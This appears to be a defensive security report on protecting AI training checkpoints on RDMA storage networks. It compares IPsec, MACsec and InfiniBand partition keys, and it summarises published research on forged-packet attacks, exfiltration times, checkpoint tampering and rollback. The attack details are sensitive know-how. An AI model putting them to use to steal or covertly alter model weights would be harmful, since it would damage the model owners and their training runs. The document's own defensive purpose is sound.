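The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, faced this problem with iWARP. In *Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (RFC 5042), Pinkerton and Deleganes (2007) call TLS inappropriate for iWARP, whether it runs beneath RDMA or on top of it.

Running TLS beneath RDMA would delay the data. An iWARP card can place a packet in its final buffer even if earlier packets are still missing. With the TLS ciphers common in 2007, the card could decrypt a packet only after all the earlier ones had arrived, so it would have had to store the later ones. TLS 1.3 no longer uses those ciphers, but it still encrypts data in records that can span several packets, and the receiver can't verify a record until all of it has arrived.

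TLS on top of RDMA would encrypt the data but not the RDMA headers. An attacker on the network path could change a header so that the network card puts the data in the wrong buffer. NFS with krb5p has a similar weakness.

IPsec avoids both problems because it protects each IP packet separately, including the RDMA headers inside. It hides the content, proves which machine sent the packet, and detects changes and replays. It therefore protects traffic after a connection opens, which DH-HMAC-CHAP does not. Pinkerton and Deleganes describe an attacker who waits for an iSCSI login to succeed, then takes over the connection by spoofing the victim's IP address. With IPsec, the attacker's packets would fail authentication.

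The IETF also considered DTLS, a version of TLS for individual packets, which could have run beneath TCP. It chose IPsec partly because iSCSI and NFS version 4 were already compatible with it.

RFC 5042 requires iWARP cards to support IPsec, but operators don't have to turn it on. The requirement doesn't apply to RoCEv2 or InfiniBand, which the InfiniBand Trade Association defines, so a RoCEv2 card may have no IPsec support.

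Pinkerton and Deleganes also warn against running IPsec only between gateways in the middle of the network. Any machine between a gateway and the storage system could then attack the unprotected traffic. A gateway at the edge of a storage network would protect traffic on a link to another building, but it would not stop attacks from a compromised machine inside the storage network.

### What happens to a RoCEv2 packet

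Linux normally runs IPsec in the kernel, which RDMA packets bypass. According to NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload*, IPsec therefore works with RoCEv2 only if the network card does all the work, which NVIDIA calls full offload. For an NVMe save, the encrypted exchange goes like this:

1. The storage system's card encrypts the RDMA read request and sends it.
2. The host's card decrypts the request, checks the memory key and reads the weights from memory.
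3. The host's card splits the weights into packets and encrypts each one. It adds a sequence number, a check value and a number that tells the receiver which key to use.
4. The storage system's card checks and decrypts each packet, then places the weights in their final buffer.

Neither processor handles the payload, so direct data placement still works. The storage software doesn't need to change either, which means the same IPsec settings can protect NVMe over Fabrics, NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct. The protection ends at the cards, and the weights are readable in the memory of both machines.

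IPsec stops forged packets from other machines on the network, but not those that a local user sends through the protected path, as Taranov and colleagues showed.

### Keys and policies for each pair of addresses

In Linux, an IPsec policy specifies which traffic to protect, and a state holds the key for traffic in one direction. NVIDIA selects traffic by source and destination IP address, and both machines need matching settings.

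A cluster of 64 hosts and 8 storage systems has 512 host-storage pairs, so it needs 1,024 keys if each direction has its own. If every machine has two addresses on the storage network and every host address can reach every storage address, there are 2,048 pairs of addresses. An administrator who forgets one may leave a path unencrypted. To prevent this, the storage system should reject unencrypted RDMA traffic on every address.

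NVIDIA's examples use keys that an administrator enters by hand. This is useful for a test but risky in production, because the encryption method, AES-GCM, becomes insecure if a machine repeats a counter value with the same key, as it could after restarting with its old key. The standard alternative is Internet Key Exchange (IKE), in which two machines authenticate each other and agree on new keys. strongSwan and Libreswan, which NVIDIA lists as ways to set up the offload, both support IKE. If the machines authenticate with certificates, the example cluster needs 72, one for each machine.

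The sequence number also needs enough bits to count every packet. Sending a 14 TB checkpoint in 4,096-byte packets takes about 3.4 billion packets, and a 32-bit counter runs out after 4.3 billion. NVIDIA's main example turns on 64-bit sequence numbers, which avoid this limit.

A card may also support only a limited number of active keys. Pinkerton and Deleganes expected this and let a machine delete an idle connection's keys and negotiate new ones later, without closing the RDMA connection. In the example cluster, each storage system needs 128 active keys, or 512 with two addresses per machine, so the buyer should ask for the card's limit.

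A store that uses IPsec still needs authentication in the storage protocol, through DH-HMAC-CHAP or krb5, because a training machine with valid IPsec keys could send another machine's NQN or, on an NFS export that accepts sys, any user number.

DH-HMAC-CHAP's formula does not tie the authentication to the IPsec keys. Pinkerton and Deleganes point to channel binding, which proves that the authenticated connection and the encrypted channel beneath it end at the same two machines. Without channel binding, the administrator has to make sure that each IPsec identity belongs to the same machine as its corresponding NQN.

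### What an observer still sees

IPsec has two modes, and NVIDIA supports both. Transport mode keeps the original IP header and encrypts what follows it, including the queue pair number, the memory key and the weights. Tunnel mode encrypts the whole original packet and adds a new IP header.

In transport mode, an observer can see which machines are communicating, when, and how much data they send. From this, the observer can estimate how often a training run saves a checkpoint and how big the checkpoint is, and so roughly how big the model is. Tunnel mode between the same two machines hides little more, because the new header still shows both addresses.

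Encryption also hides the port numbers that switches often use to spread traffic over several paths. All the traffic between two machines may then take the same path, so a performance test should include the real switches.

### Which cards support IPsec, and at what speed

NVIDIA sells some cards in versions with and without encryption, so the buyer has to check the exact model. The offload also needs Linux 6.6 or later.

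| Card | IPsec for RoCEv2 | Published speed | MACsec for RoCEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-6 | No | Not applicable | No |
| ConnectX-6 Dx | Only where a hypervisor controls IPsec | May be limited on links of 100 Gb/s or more | No |
| BlueField-2 | Yes | May be limited on links of 100 Gb/s or more | No |
| ConnectX-7 | Yes | Card reaches 400 Gb/s; no separate figure for IPsec | Yes |
| ConnectX-8 | Expected, since the card supports IPsec | Full network speed, up to two 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports | Unclear; listed as a standard but not as an encryption feature |
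| ConnectX-9 | Expected, since the card supports IPsec | Card reaches 800 Gb/s; no separate figure for IPsec | Not listed |

A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines, so ConnectX-6 Dx may not suit training machines that run Linux directly on the hardware.

NVIDIA (2025) describes the encryption in ConnectX-7 as in-line, meaning the card encrypts packets as it sends them. Burstein (2025) promises "line rate network encryption" for ConnectX-8 in the slides *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC*, but doesn't include a measurement of encrypted RDMA. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC* datasheet lists hardware acceleration for IPsec with 128-bit and 256-bit keys. ConnectX-9 is very new, and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) cover a general release from June.

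Most of these cards are fast enough for ordinary checkpoint traffic. The production run in Lockwood's data would send each of 8 storage systems about 52 Gb/s. At 200 GB/s, the top of Lockwood's range, each would receive 200 Gb/s. That is within ConnectX-7's total bandwidth but in the range where NVIDIA warns about BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx.

RDMA traffic may bypass a working IPsec connection. In the support forum thread *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, a user named Sunil reported that the card encrypted ordinary network traffic but apparently not RoCEv2. NVIDIA's support engineer suggested that the cause was a driver bug fixed in Linux 6.15. The machine also ran Linux 6.1, which is older than NVIDIA's minimum, and the thread ends without confirming the cause. Administrators should therefore test with RDMA traffic and check the card's IPsec counters. A better test is to capture the packets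 on the network with a separate machine, as NVIDIA's support staff suggest in *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*.

### MACsec protects links, usually one at a time

MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE) encrypts Ethernet frames. In the usual setup, the training machine's network card encrypts each frame for the switch at the other end of the cable. The switch decrypts the frame, decides where to send it and encrypts it again for the next link. This hides the weights and IP addresses from anyone who taps a cable, but an attacker who controls a switch can read and change everything that passes through it.

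Like software IPsec, software MACsec can't encrypt RoCE traffic. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features History* says that hardware offload makes this possible on ConnectX-7 and later cards, but the manuals for the newer cards are less clear. The ConnectX-8 manual lists 802.1AE among its standards but not MACsec among its encryption features, and the ConnectX-9 manual lists only IPsec and PSP. Anyone planning to use MACsec on either card should first confirm that it is supported.

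Two machines on the same Ethernet network can also use MACsec directly with each other, and the switches between them forward the encrypted frames without decrypting them. *mlx5 MACsec RoCEv2 support* (Romanovsky, 2023), a set of Linux patches, describes this arrangement, in which each machine identifies the other by its MAC address, the hardware address of its Ethernet port. It doesn't work across a router, because a router has to read the IP header, which MACsec encrypts. IPsec is the better choice for large clusters, which often route storage traffic between networks.

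In Romanovsky's example, each machine has one IP address for the ordinary network port and another for the MACsec interface. RDMA traffic that uses the ordinary address isn't encrypted, so training machines must connect to the storage system's MACsec address. If the port and the MACsec interface have the same IP address, the driver turns off RDMA on the port.

A 32-bit packet counter would run out in about 6 minutes on a 400 Gb/s link full of 4,096-byte packets, and the two ends would then need a new key. NVIDIA's *MACsec Full Offload* also supports an extended version with a longer counter, which is the sensible choice for checkpoint traffic.

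MACsec is worth using on cables that leave a locked room, especially if the switches are trustworthy. Protecting the store against a compromised switch requires encryption between the two machines.

### Why InfiniBand can't use IPsec

IPsec can't protect native InfiniBand RDMA traffic because that traffic doesn't use IP packets. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* explains that InfiniBand switches forward packets by local identifiers. A central program called the subnet manager assigns these identifiers to the ports.

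This is easy to miss because machines on InfiniBand usually have IP addresses too. NVM Express requires these addresses for NVMe over RDMA, but only to set up the connection. The checkpoint travels in InfiniBand packets. IPsec configured for those addresses can therefore protect ordinary IP traffic on the same network while leaving the checkpoint readable.

Diamond (2022) identifies the same conflict in *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption*, a US Air Force thesis. InfiniBand is fast because its hardware bypasses the kernel, where much IP encryption software runs.

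### What partition keys can and can't do

InfiniBand divides a network into partitions, much as VLANs divide an Ethernet network. Every data packet includes a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the other bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. The receiving card accepts the packet only if the partition matches and at least one of the two machines is a full member. Switches can make the same check if the administrator turns it on.

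This is useful for a checkpoint store. If the storage systems are full members of a partition and the training machines are limited members, each training machine can use that partition to reach the storage but not the other training machines. The training machines need a second partition to communicate with one another.

The subnet manager assigns the partitions, and software on a training machine can't choose a different one. A separate management key protects these settings. This gives fairly strong separation if the cards, switches and subnet manager are trustworthy.

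However, the partition key can't prove a machine's identity, because all members of a partition use the same 15-bit number and send it over the network unencrypted. NVIDIA describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens that are "not involved in cryptographic operations," so they don't encrypt the weights or protect packets from undetected changes.

The subnet manager also has to identify the machine on each port. It does this by reading each card's GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* calls faking a GUID nearly impossible, but the company's security guide warns that an untrusted card could do it. The guide is more convincing because it explains how the attack would work. The subnet manager isolates cards with duplicate GUIDs, but this may not help if the real machine is switched off. The guide recommends a fixed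 list of which GUID belongs on which switch port, which is worth having on any shared cluster. Even then, the check depends on which port the machine is plugged into and doesn't require the machine to prove that it holds a secret.

NVIDIA says in a 2026 article that partition keys separate tenants "cryptographically," which contradicts the guide. A buyer shouldn't treat that wording as evidence of encryption.

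### Encryption on current InfiniBand hardware

NVIDIA's documentation doesn't show link or transport encryption for InfiniBand inside a data center. ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 support both InfiniBand and Ethernet, but the network encryption their manuals describe, IPsec and PSP, is for IP traffic. So the same card may be able to encrypt a checkpoint in Ethernet mode but not in InfiniBand mode.

NVIDIA's *MetroX-3 XC TQ8400 User Manual* describes an appliance that extends an InfiniBand network up to 40 kilometers, and some models encrypt the traffic between sites. Each site has one appliance, and the two communicate over Ethernet. According to NVIDIA's *General MetroX Deployment Guidelines*, the InfiniBand devices on either side don't detect the appliances. The checkpoint is still unencrypted between the training machine and the first appliance, and between the second appliance and the storage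 system. Pinkerton and Deleganes warned about this gateway arrangement.

On native InfiniBand, krb5p and SMB encryption can still protect the data because both encrypt it before it reaches the card. For NVMe, an operator can use TCP with TLS over the network's IP addresses or encrypt the checkpoint before saving it.

### Newer encrypted transports

Some newer network technologies include encryption from the start, but support in a network card doesn't mean that a storage product can use it.

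Ultra Ethernet is a new transport for AI and high-performance computing that also moves data directly between memories. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* reports that version 1.0 of the specification, from June 2025, includes a security layer that borrows ideas from IPsec and PSP. The layer is incompatible with earlier protocols, so both the training machines and the storage system would need to support it. The 2023 NVM Express specification for RDMA lists InfiniBand, RoCE and iWARP as network types, but it predates Ultra Ethernet 1.0, so a buyer should check whether the current revision includes Ultra Ethernet.

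PSP is an open-source protocol from Google that lets network cards encrypt packets. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Upstream Release Notes* list PSP support in Linux and in the driver for ConnectX-7 and later cards. This doesn't necessarily mean that NVMe or NFS over RDMA can use it.

Cloud providers may also encrypt traffic in their own network cards. The customer needs to know whether this encryption covers RDMA, and whether it protects traffic to the storage service or only traffic between rented machines. For any of these technologies, the vendor should be able to name a storage product and software version that supports it.

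### Protections by option

| Option | Host authentication | User authentication | Integrity | Confidentiality | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec between machines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The cards in the training machine and storage system |
| IPsec between gateways | Gateways only | No | Between gateways only | Between gateways only | The two gateways |
| MACsec on each link | Neighboring device only | No | On the link, not inside switches | On the link, not inside switches | A card and a switch, or two switches |
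| MACsec between machines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Two cards on the same Ethernet network |
| InfiniBand partition keys | No | No | No | No | None; they only restrict which ports can communicate |
| MetroX-3 XC with encryption | No | No | Not stated in the manual | Between sites only | The two appliances |

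## What an attacker on the storage network gains

An attacker who can connect to an unprotected checkpoint store can copy, change and delete its checkpoints without exploiting any software fault. An attacker who can only watch the traffic can still copy the data in it. Authentication keeps unknown machines out and encryption prevents eavesdropping, but a user on a trusted machine may still be able to insert forged packets into someone else's storage connection. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2022, and the fixes known since then are partial.

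### Connecting as an ordinary client

An NVMe subsystem that admits any host gives an attacker's machine the same access to the raw blocks as a training machine. The storage system treats the attacker's connection as an ordinary one. If the attacker has copied a training machine's NQN, the log shows that machine's name.

An attacker can read checkpoints well enough from a volume that is in use, because a finished checkpoint file no longer changes. Writing to the volume unnoticed is harder. The training machine keeps part of the file system in memory, and the file system isn't designed for another machine to change the blocks, so an outside write can damage the whole volume. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to change a few weights quietly, though not for one who wants to destroy the checkpoints.

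If a parallel file system spreads each checkpoint over several arrays, one open volume contains only fragments. The attacker also needs the other volumes and the records of how the pieces fit together. This slows the attacker down but isn't much protection, since an administrator who left one array open probably configured the others the same way.

An NFS export that accepts sys is easier to steal from, because the attacker can send the owner's user ID and request a file by name. If the training software stores weights and optimizer state in separate files, the attacker can take the 2 TB of 16-bit weights and leave the other 12 TB. Replacing a single shard is just as easy and doesn't affect anything else on the server.

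An SMB share requires a login, so an unknown machine gets nothing unless the share admits guests or the attacker has someone's password.

### Copying the traffic

An eavesdropper sends nothing to the storage system, so the system's logs don't record the theft. But capturing enough of the traffic is difficult. In the example cluster with 8 storage systems, a tap on the cable to one of them captures about an eighth of each checkpoint. A compromised switch in the middle of the network may carry all of the traffic, but the attacker then has to send the copy somewhere. At 52 GB/s, the rate of the production run in Lockwood's data, the copy alone would fill more than one 400 Gb/s port.

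A patient attacker could instead use a tap to collect some shards from one save and the rest from another. These shards wouldn't match exactly, because they would come from different points in training. Shards of the final checkpoint would match, because its weights no longer change and the same data crosses the network every time someone loads it for testing or copies it elsewhere.

Unencrypted RDMA traffic also exposes the queue pair numbers, sequence numbers and memory keys in the packet headers. An attacker would otherwise have to guess these values to forge packets. Taranov and colleagues add that the RDMA connection manager, the software that opens and closes connections, sends its connection settings unencrypted.

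### Why forged packets look genuine

*NeVerMore*, a study from ETH Zurich, examines what an attacker can do when the storage system already refuses unauthorized machines. The attacker is either a local user with an ordinary account on a machine at one end of the storage connection, who uses the same network card, or a remote administrator who controls another machine on the network. Neither can eavesdrop or open their own storage connection.

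*Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications* (Taranov, 2022) describes a typical case in which the operating system connects to a remote drive and puts a file system on it, and the attacker is a local user of that machine. Many shared training machines fit this description.

The forgery depends on two weaknesses that would be fairly harmless separately. An RDMA packet contains the number of its destination queue pair but not the number of the one that sent it. The cards in the study also let any user create a queue pair with the same destination as someone else's connection. The receiving card therefore can't tell the attacker's packets from the victim's. With ordinary network connections, the operating system prevents this by not letting normal users build raw packets. RDMA programs bypass the operating system and send requests straight to the card, so even the kernel's own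 connections are vulnerable.

The attacker still needs the right queue pair number and the right packet sequence number. Each has 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possible values:

- **Queue pair numbers.** Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards of five models, three from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and two from Broadcom. All five models assigned the numbers in order and started from a fixed low value after a reboot. Storage software often connects soon after a reboot, so its numbers are easy to predict.
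- **Sequence numbers.** These start at a random value, but a wrong guess doesn't harm the connection, so an attacker can try them all. This took 1.6 seconds on a 25 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx card.

That is about eight times faster than the tool in *ReDMArk*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues). The older tool also needed administrator rights and didn't work on native InfiniBand.

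A remote administrator must also use the victim's address, because the receiving card compares the sender's address with the one it has on record. On RoCE, an administrator can give their own machine the victim's IP address. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager assigns the addresses, which should make this harder, but the researchers temporarily changed the address every time they tried on their own cluster, for long enough to send forged packets. Central control of addresses is therefore a weak defense against someone who administers a machine on the network.

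### Seven attacks and what stops them

Taranov and colleagues describe seven attacks on NVMe over Fabrics and examine each with no protection, with DH-HMAC-CHAP authentication and with IPsec. The results for no protection and for authentication are identical, so they share a column here:

| Attack | Effect | Local user, no protection or authentication | Local user, IPsec | Remote administrator, no protection or authentication | Remote administrator, IPsec |
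|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged request | Storage carries out a false command | Works | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Forged response | Client believes a command has finished | Works | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Memory corruption | Client uses false data | Works, but harder on Linux | Works, but harder on Linux | Works, but harder on Linux | Blocked |
| Using up connections | New connections fail | Works, unless Linux limits each user | Works, unless Linux limits each user | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
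| False congestion signals | Connection slows down | Needs administrator rights | Needs administrator rights | Works | Blocked |
| Forged disconnect | Connection closes | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Invalid packet | Connection breaks | Works | Works | Works | Blocked |

Authentication does not stop the attack because it ends before the attack begins, and the forged packets need only the right address and numbers. The paper assumes that authentication keeps unauthorized machines out. It describes authentication as available only over TCP, but the same reasoning applies over RDMA.

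IPsec blocks five of the six attacks available to the remote administrator, who doesn't have the keys, but none of the local user's. The card chooses the IPsec key from the two machines' addresses, so it encrypts the local user's forged packets with the same key as the victim's real ones. Tests on two ConnectX-6 Dx cards with IPsec turned on confirmed this.

In the remaining remote attack, the attacker sends the connection manager a forged disconnect message. The connection manager accepts messages from any RDMA program on the network and uses secret connection keys to verify them, but the key generator is weak. The researchers found the keys within an hour on a machine where they could log in. Their paper treats the attack as possible from anywhere on the network, even with IPsec on. If the storage system rejects all unencrypted RDMA traffic, the attacker would presumably need a machine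 with its own valid IPsec connection, which in a training cluster could be any other training machine.

### False data, in storage or in memory

The researchers forged small write requests, which carry their data inside the command, and both the Linux and SPDK storage software wrote the false data to the drive. Such writes are usually under 4 KB, or about 2,000 16-bit weights, which is a tiny part of a checkpoint. But an attacker can write to any block on the volume, including those that hold the file system's records.

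The visible effect on the victim depends on its client software. When the real client sends its next request, the storage system's card drops it as a duplicate, because the forged packet has already used that sequence number. A Linux client waits for a response that never comes, and the connection breaks. An SPDK client can mistake the response to the forged request for the response to its own, so it could treat a write as finished when the storage system never carried it out.

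A forged response can also interfere with a save by making the training machine treat a buffer as free while the storage system is still fetching data from it. If the machine then reuses the buffer, the saved checkpoint will contain a mixture of old and new contents. The researchers produced this corruption by running their tool as an ordinary user on the storage machine.

By corrupting memory, an attacker can change a checkpoint as the client loads it. The attacker puts false data into the buffer where the client expects to receive a block, and the real data doesn't arrive because its sequence numbers are now out of date. The client then uses the false data, but the copy on the drive remains correct, so checking the stored file afterwards would find nothing wrong. The training machine therefore has to check the data it has loaded.

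This attack worked against SPDK, which registers its memory once, keeps it open and uses a single memory key for all of it. Linux opens memory for one transfer at a time and closes it afterwards. Taranov and colleagues call the Linux software "mostly resilient" and assume very specific conditions for an attack on it, including that the attacker has seen the latest sequence number and memory key.

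None of these tests copied stored data to the attacker. A forged read request would usually deliver the data to the victim's memory. An attacker who can overwrite any block might be able to change the checkpoint's file permissions and then read it normally, but the paper doesn't demonstrate this. Its results are much stronger evidence that an attacker can damage or falsify checkpoints than that an attacker can steal them.

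### Making a checkpoint too slow to finish

Switches in an RDMA network mark packets when traffic builds up, and the receiving card then sends messages that slow the sender down. These messages aren't authenticated. Taranov and colleagues sent 10 million forged ones over 20 seconds, and the victim's connection slowed from 2,713 to 0.04 MB/s. Sending the same messages to a different connection on the card had no effect on the victim, which confirms that the false signals, not the extra traffic, caused the slowdown.

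If 64 hosts each save an equal shard of a 14 TB checkpoint, each sends about 219 GB. That takes 81 seconds at the normal speed in the test and about 63 days at the reduced one. The checkpoint isn't complete until every shard has arrived, so slowing one host delays the whole checkpoint. The attacker would have to keep sending the false signals, which gives the operator time to notice.

Later research shows that an attacker can cause a severe slowdown without forging anything. A network card keeps the details of active connections in a small, fast memory. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier attack in which one user of a shared ConnectX-6 card opens 100 connections and pushes another user's details out of this memory. The victim's speed fell from 91.5 to 3.3 Gb/s, although the link was less than half full. At that speed, one host's 219 GB would take almost 9 minutes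 instead of 19 seconds.

*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes similar attacks between containers that share a card, some of which fill the card's memory while others overload its processing. *LoRDMA* shows that short bursts of traffic can slow connections several switches away by triggering the network's congestion controls. Encryption and authentication don't stop such attacks because they use real packets.

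### How far the results reach

The *NeVerMore* tests cover cards up to ConnectX-6 Dx, not the newer models that many AI clusters use. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes RoCE's built-in checks as insufficient, but bases this on earlier studies rather than new tests. It is therefore unclear whether the newest cards assign queue pair numbers less predictably, and a buyer should ask the manufacturer.

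The local user also has to share the physical card with the storage connection and be able to use RDMA directly. Training jobs usually need RDMA to communicate with each other, so removing that access isn't practical. Separating users can help, because Taranov and colleagues assume that the attacker and the storage software don't have separate virtual cards. They also point out that a BlueField card can connect to remote storage itself and present it to the machine as a local drive. Users then don't share an RDMA driver with the storage connection, which prevents the local attacks.

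The researchers tested only NVMe over Fabrics, but they say the underlying weaknesses affect any program that uses RDMA. NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct should therefore be vulnerable to packet injection too, with different results:

- **NFS with sys** has no way to recognize a forged call.
- **NFS with krb5** should reject a forged call but can't detect false data placed directly in a client's buffer.
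- **NFS with krb5i or krb5p, and SMB with signing or encryption,** should detect both.

Even the strongest of these settings doesn't keep a connection open if an attacker breaks it with an invalid packet.

### Proposed fixes and what has changed

The most direct fix is to include the sender's queue pair number in every packet, which would require a four-byte header and a change to the InfiniBand standard. New firmware could instead stop users from creating two connections to the same destination. Taranov and colleagues consider this less reliable because it could slow down new connections and let an attacker discover which destinations other users are connected to.

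NVMe could also add its own protection. The researchers propose two keyed checksums in each message, one for the message and one for the data that travels separately. The receiver would close the buffer to remote access before checking the data, as Lever and colleagues recommend for NFS. The scheme would work with existing cards, but NVM Express would have to add it to the specification. The researchers reported the weaknesses to Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before publishing the paper.

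*NeVerMore* recommends that the storage system stop opening its memory to remote machines, because the client never needs to read or write it. SPDK made this change in Marchuk's *rdma*, which leaves the client's memory open to remote reads and writes. A later change, Marchuk's *lib/rdma_utils*, keeps the same settings except for iWARP, which requires remote write access. Neither change's description mentions *NeVerMore*, so the first may have had a different motive. The changes don't affect the more serious attack, which targets the client and causes a training machine to load false data.

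A June 2023 Linux patch should stop ordinary users from sending forged disconnects, although nobody appears to have published a test. Messages to the connection manager must include a number called a queue key. The InfiniBand specification reserves some of these keys for privileged software, but Linux let ordinary users choose them until the patch. Gunthorpe (2023), in *RDMA/uverbs*, asked for the patch to go into older supported kernels as well, and in a later summary of changes described it as restricting the keys to root. Code published by CentOS shows that the key for the connection manager's reserved queue pair is one of the restricted ones.

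An administrator can reverse this to support old programs, using a setting that Pandit's *rdma-system(8)* calls privileged-qkey. The setting should stay off on any machine that several people use. Leaving it off doesn't restrict an attacker who has root on another machine.

Linux can limit how many RDMA objects each group of programs creates, so that one user can't take all the connections. Taranov and colleagues found that few administrators knew about this feature. It is worth turning on, but Wang and colleagues call it too coarse to protect the card's fast memory, because connections, memory regions and other objects all count toward one limit. Their own software sets separate limits and reduced the victim's loss of speed from 94.5% to 0.08%. They describe their software as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary.

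### From access to consequences

What an attacker can do to a checkpoint depends on whether the store provides files or blocks:

| Goal | Write access to files | Write access to blocks | Forged packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Yes, one file at a time if necessary | Yes, after reading the file system | Not demonstrated |
| Alter the weights | Yes | Yes, but may damage a volume in use | Yes, in small pieces |
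| Run code when the checkpoint loads | Yes, if the file format allows it | Yes, if the file format allows it | Possible in principle |
| Delete checkpoints | Yes | Yes, by overwriting them | Can make them unusable |
| Restore an old version | Yes, if a copy exists | Yes, if a copy exists | Impractical for large files |

File access is usually enough for all five, and it is more precise than block access. Block access matters most where an operator has secured the file servers but left the storage arrays behind them open, because it bypasses every user check on those servers.

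### How long copying takes

The minimum time to copy a checkpoint is its size divided by the speed of the link. For 2 TB at 400 Gb/s:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) = 40 seconds

| What the attacker copies | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 16-bit weights (140 GB) | 19 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 11 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 405 billion parameters, 16-bit weights (810 GB) | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes | 65 seconds | 16 seconds |
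| 1 trillion parameters, 16-bit weights (2 TB) | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, full checkpoint (14 TB) | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Real transfers take longer, since the storage system and the attacker's drives may be slower than the network. Even so, an alarm that takes five minutes to reach a person would probably be too late to stop a copy inside the cluster. Every training machine also reads a checkpoint at full speed after a restart, so a large burst of reads isn't suspicious in itself.

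The attacker still has to get the weights out of the building. The internet connection is probably much slower than the storage network, or more closely monitored. At 1 Gb/s, moving 2 TB takes over four hours, which gives the operator a much better chance to notice.

### Altering a checkpoint

Random changes to a checkpoint are likely to cause an error when it loads or a sudden drop in the model's performance. A skilled attacker could make a less obvious change by copying the checkpoint, training it a little further to add an unwanted behavior, and putting it back. This requires write access to the whole checkpoint and enough computing power to train the model, so few attackers could do it to the largest models.

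An attacker could also target the optimizer state. Falsifying Adam's running averages might cause the same kind of loss spikes as leaving them out of the checkpoint, and an engineer could easily mistake these for ordinary training instability.

Altering a checkpoint has no effect until someone loads it. If the training machines recover from most failures using their own drives, they may not load the copy on shared storage for a long time. The final checkpoint is a more dependable target, because someone will load it to test or use the model.

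### Running code on the training machines

Some checkpoint formats can contain code as well as numbers. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, traditionally saves checkpoints with pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when loaded. An attacker who can replace such a file may be able to run code on every machine that loads it.

An attacker with write access to storage can take control of the training job by planting a malicious file whose code the job runs. The code has the job's permissions, so it can read the model from memory and use any Kerberos tickets or keys that the job can reach. Encrypting the network traffic doesn't prevent this, because the storage system delivers the malicious file over the encrypted connection.

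Since version 2.6, PyTorch loads only data and a limited set of object types by default, but a script can turn this restriction off. Formats that store only numbers and their descriptions, such as safetensors, are a better choice for weights. An attacker can still change the numbers in these files, so the training machine needs to check a signature before loading them.

### Deleting or rolling back saved work

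An attacker who deletes only the newest checkpoint destroys little work if the previous one is intact. With a save every 40 minutes, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would lose up to about 10,700 accelerator-hours. Deleting every checkpoint from a 30-day run could wipe out 11.5 million accelerator-hours, unless copies exist somewhere the attacker can't reach. A copy on the same server offers little protection if the same account can delete it.

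Rolling back a checkpoint is harder to detect than deleting it. The attacker replaces the current checkpoint with a real one from an earlier date, and training resumes from the wrong point. The old version might also lack a correction that the team has made since. *sNVMe-oF* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025) explains that simple hashing doesn't detect this, because the old data is valid and still matches its old hash. The same applies to a signature. The training machine needs a trusted record of which version is the latest, kept outside the storage system that the attacker controls.

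An attacker could also replace only some of the shards with older versions. In a checkpoint from 1,024 processes, every file could then be genuine even though that combination of files never existed during training. Checking each file separately wouldn't reveal this, so the trusted record has to cover the complete set.

Chrapek and colleagues assume the attacker may be another customer or an administrator of the data center, and they don't trust the storage devices. A secure channel doesn't help against someone who controls the storage system.

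### Known incidents

There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing or altering a checkpoint over NVMe over Fabrics, NFS over RDMA or SMB Direct. The forged-packet attacks are known only from research.

The closest recent case is at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), attackers went through an outside cloud provider to reach the company's development machines on October 24 and ran their own workload there. They took datasets and other AI-related data, along with billing records. The report doesn't name a storage protocol or mention checkpoints, but the attackers ran programs on machines the company trusted, and sys exports and shared network cards offer the least protection against attackers in that position.

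The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. Reading from an open volume or a sys export looks like normal use, so a victim might never notice the theft. A company that did notice might not publish which protocol the attacker used.

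## How often protection is left off, and what it costs

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many RDMA storage systems run without authentication or encryption, but default settings, vendor examples and internet scans suggest that unprotected stores are common. People often blame slower performance, which is a fair explanation for missing encryption and integrity checks. Missing authentication is better explained by key management and gaps in product support, because authentication barely affects throughput.

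### Defaults and examples

Many administrators never change defaults, so defaults are a reasonable first guide to what is running. *One (Thread) Can Keep a (PRNG) Secret, but not Two* (2026), a security study, reports that NFS uses the sys security flavor by default and that sys isn't considered secure. Myklebust and Lever describe the use of sys as widespread. They give no numbers, but both have worked on the Linux NFS code for years and are well placed to know.

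The first example in SPDK's *NVMe over Fabrics Target* creates a subsystem that any host can connect to over RDMA. The example is plainly a demonstration, because it exports a small piece of memory instead of a real drive. But someone could copy it, replace the memory with a checkpoint volume and leave the other settings unchanged. SPDK authenticates a host only if the administrator has assigned keys to it.

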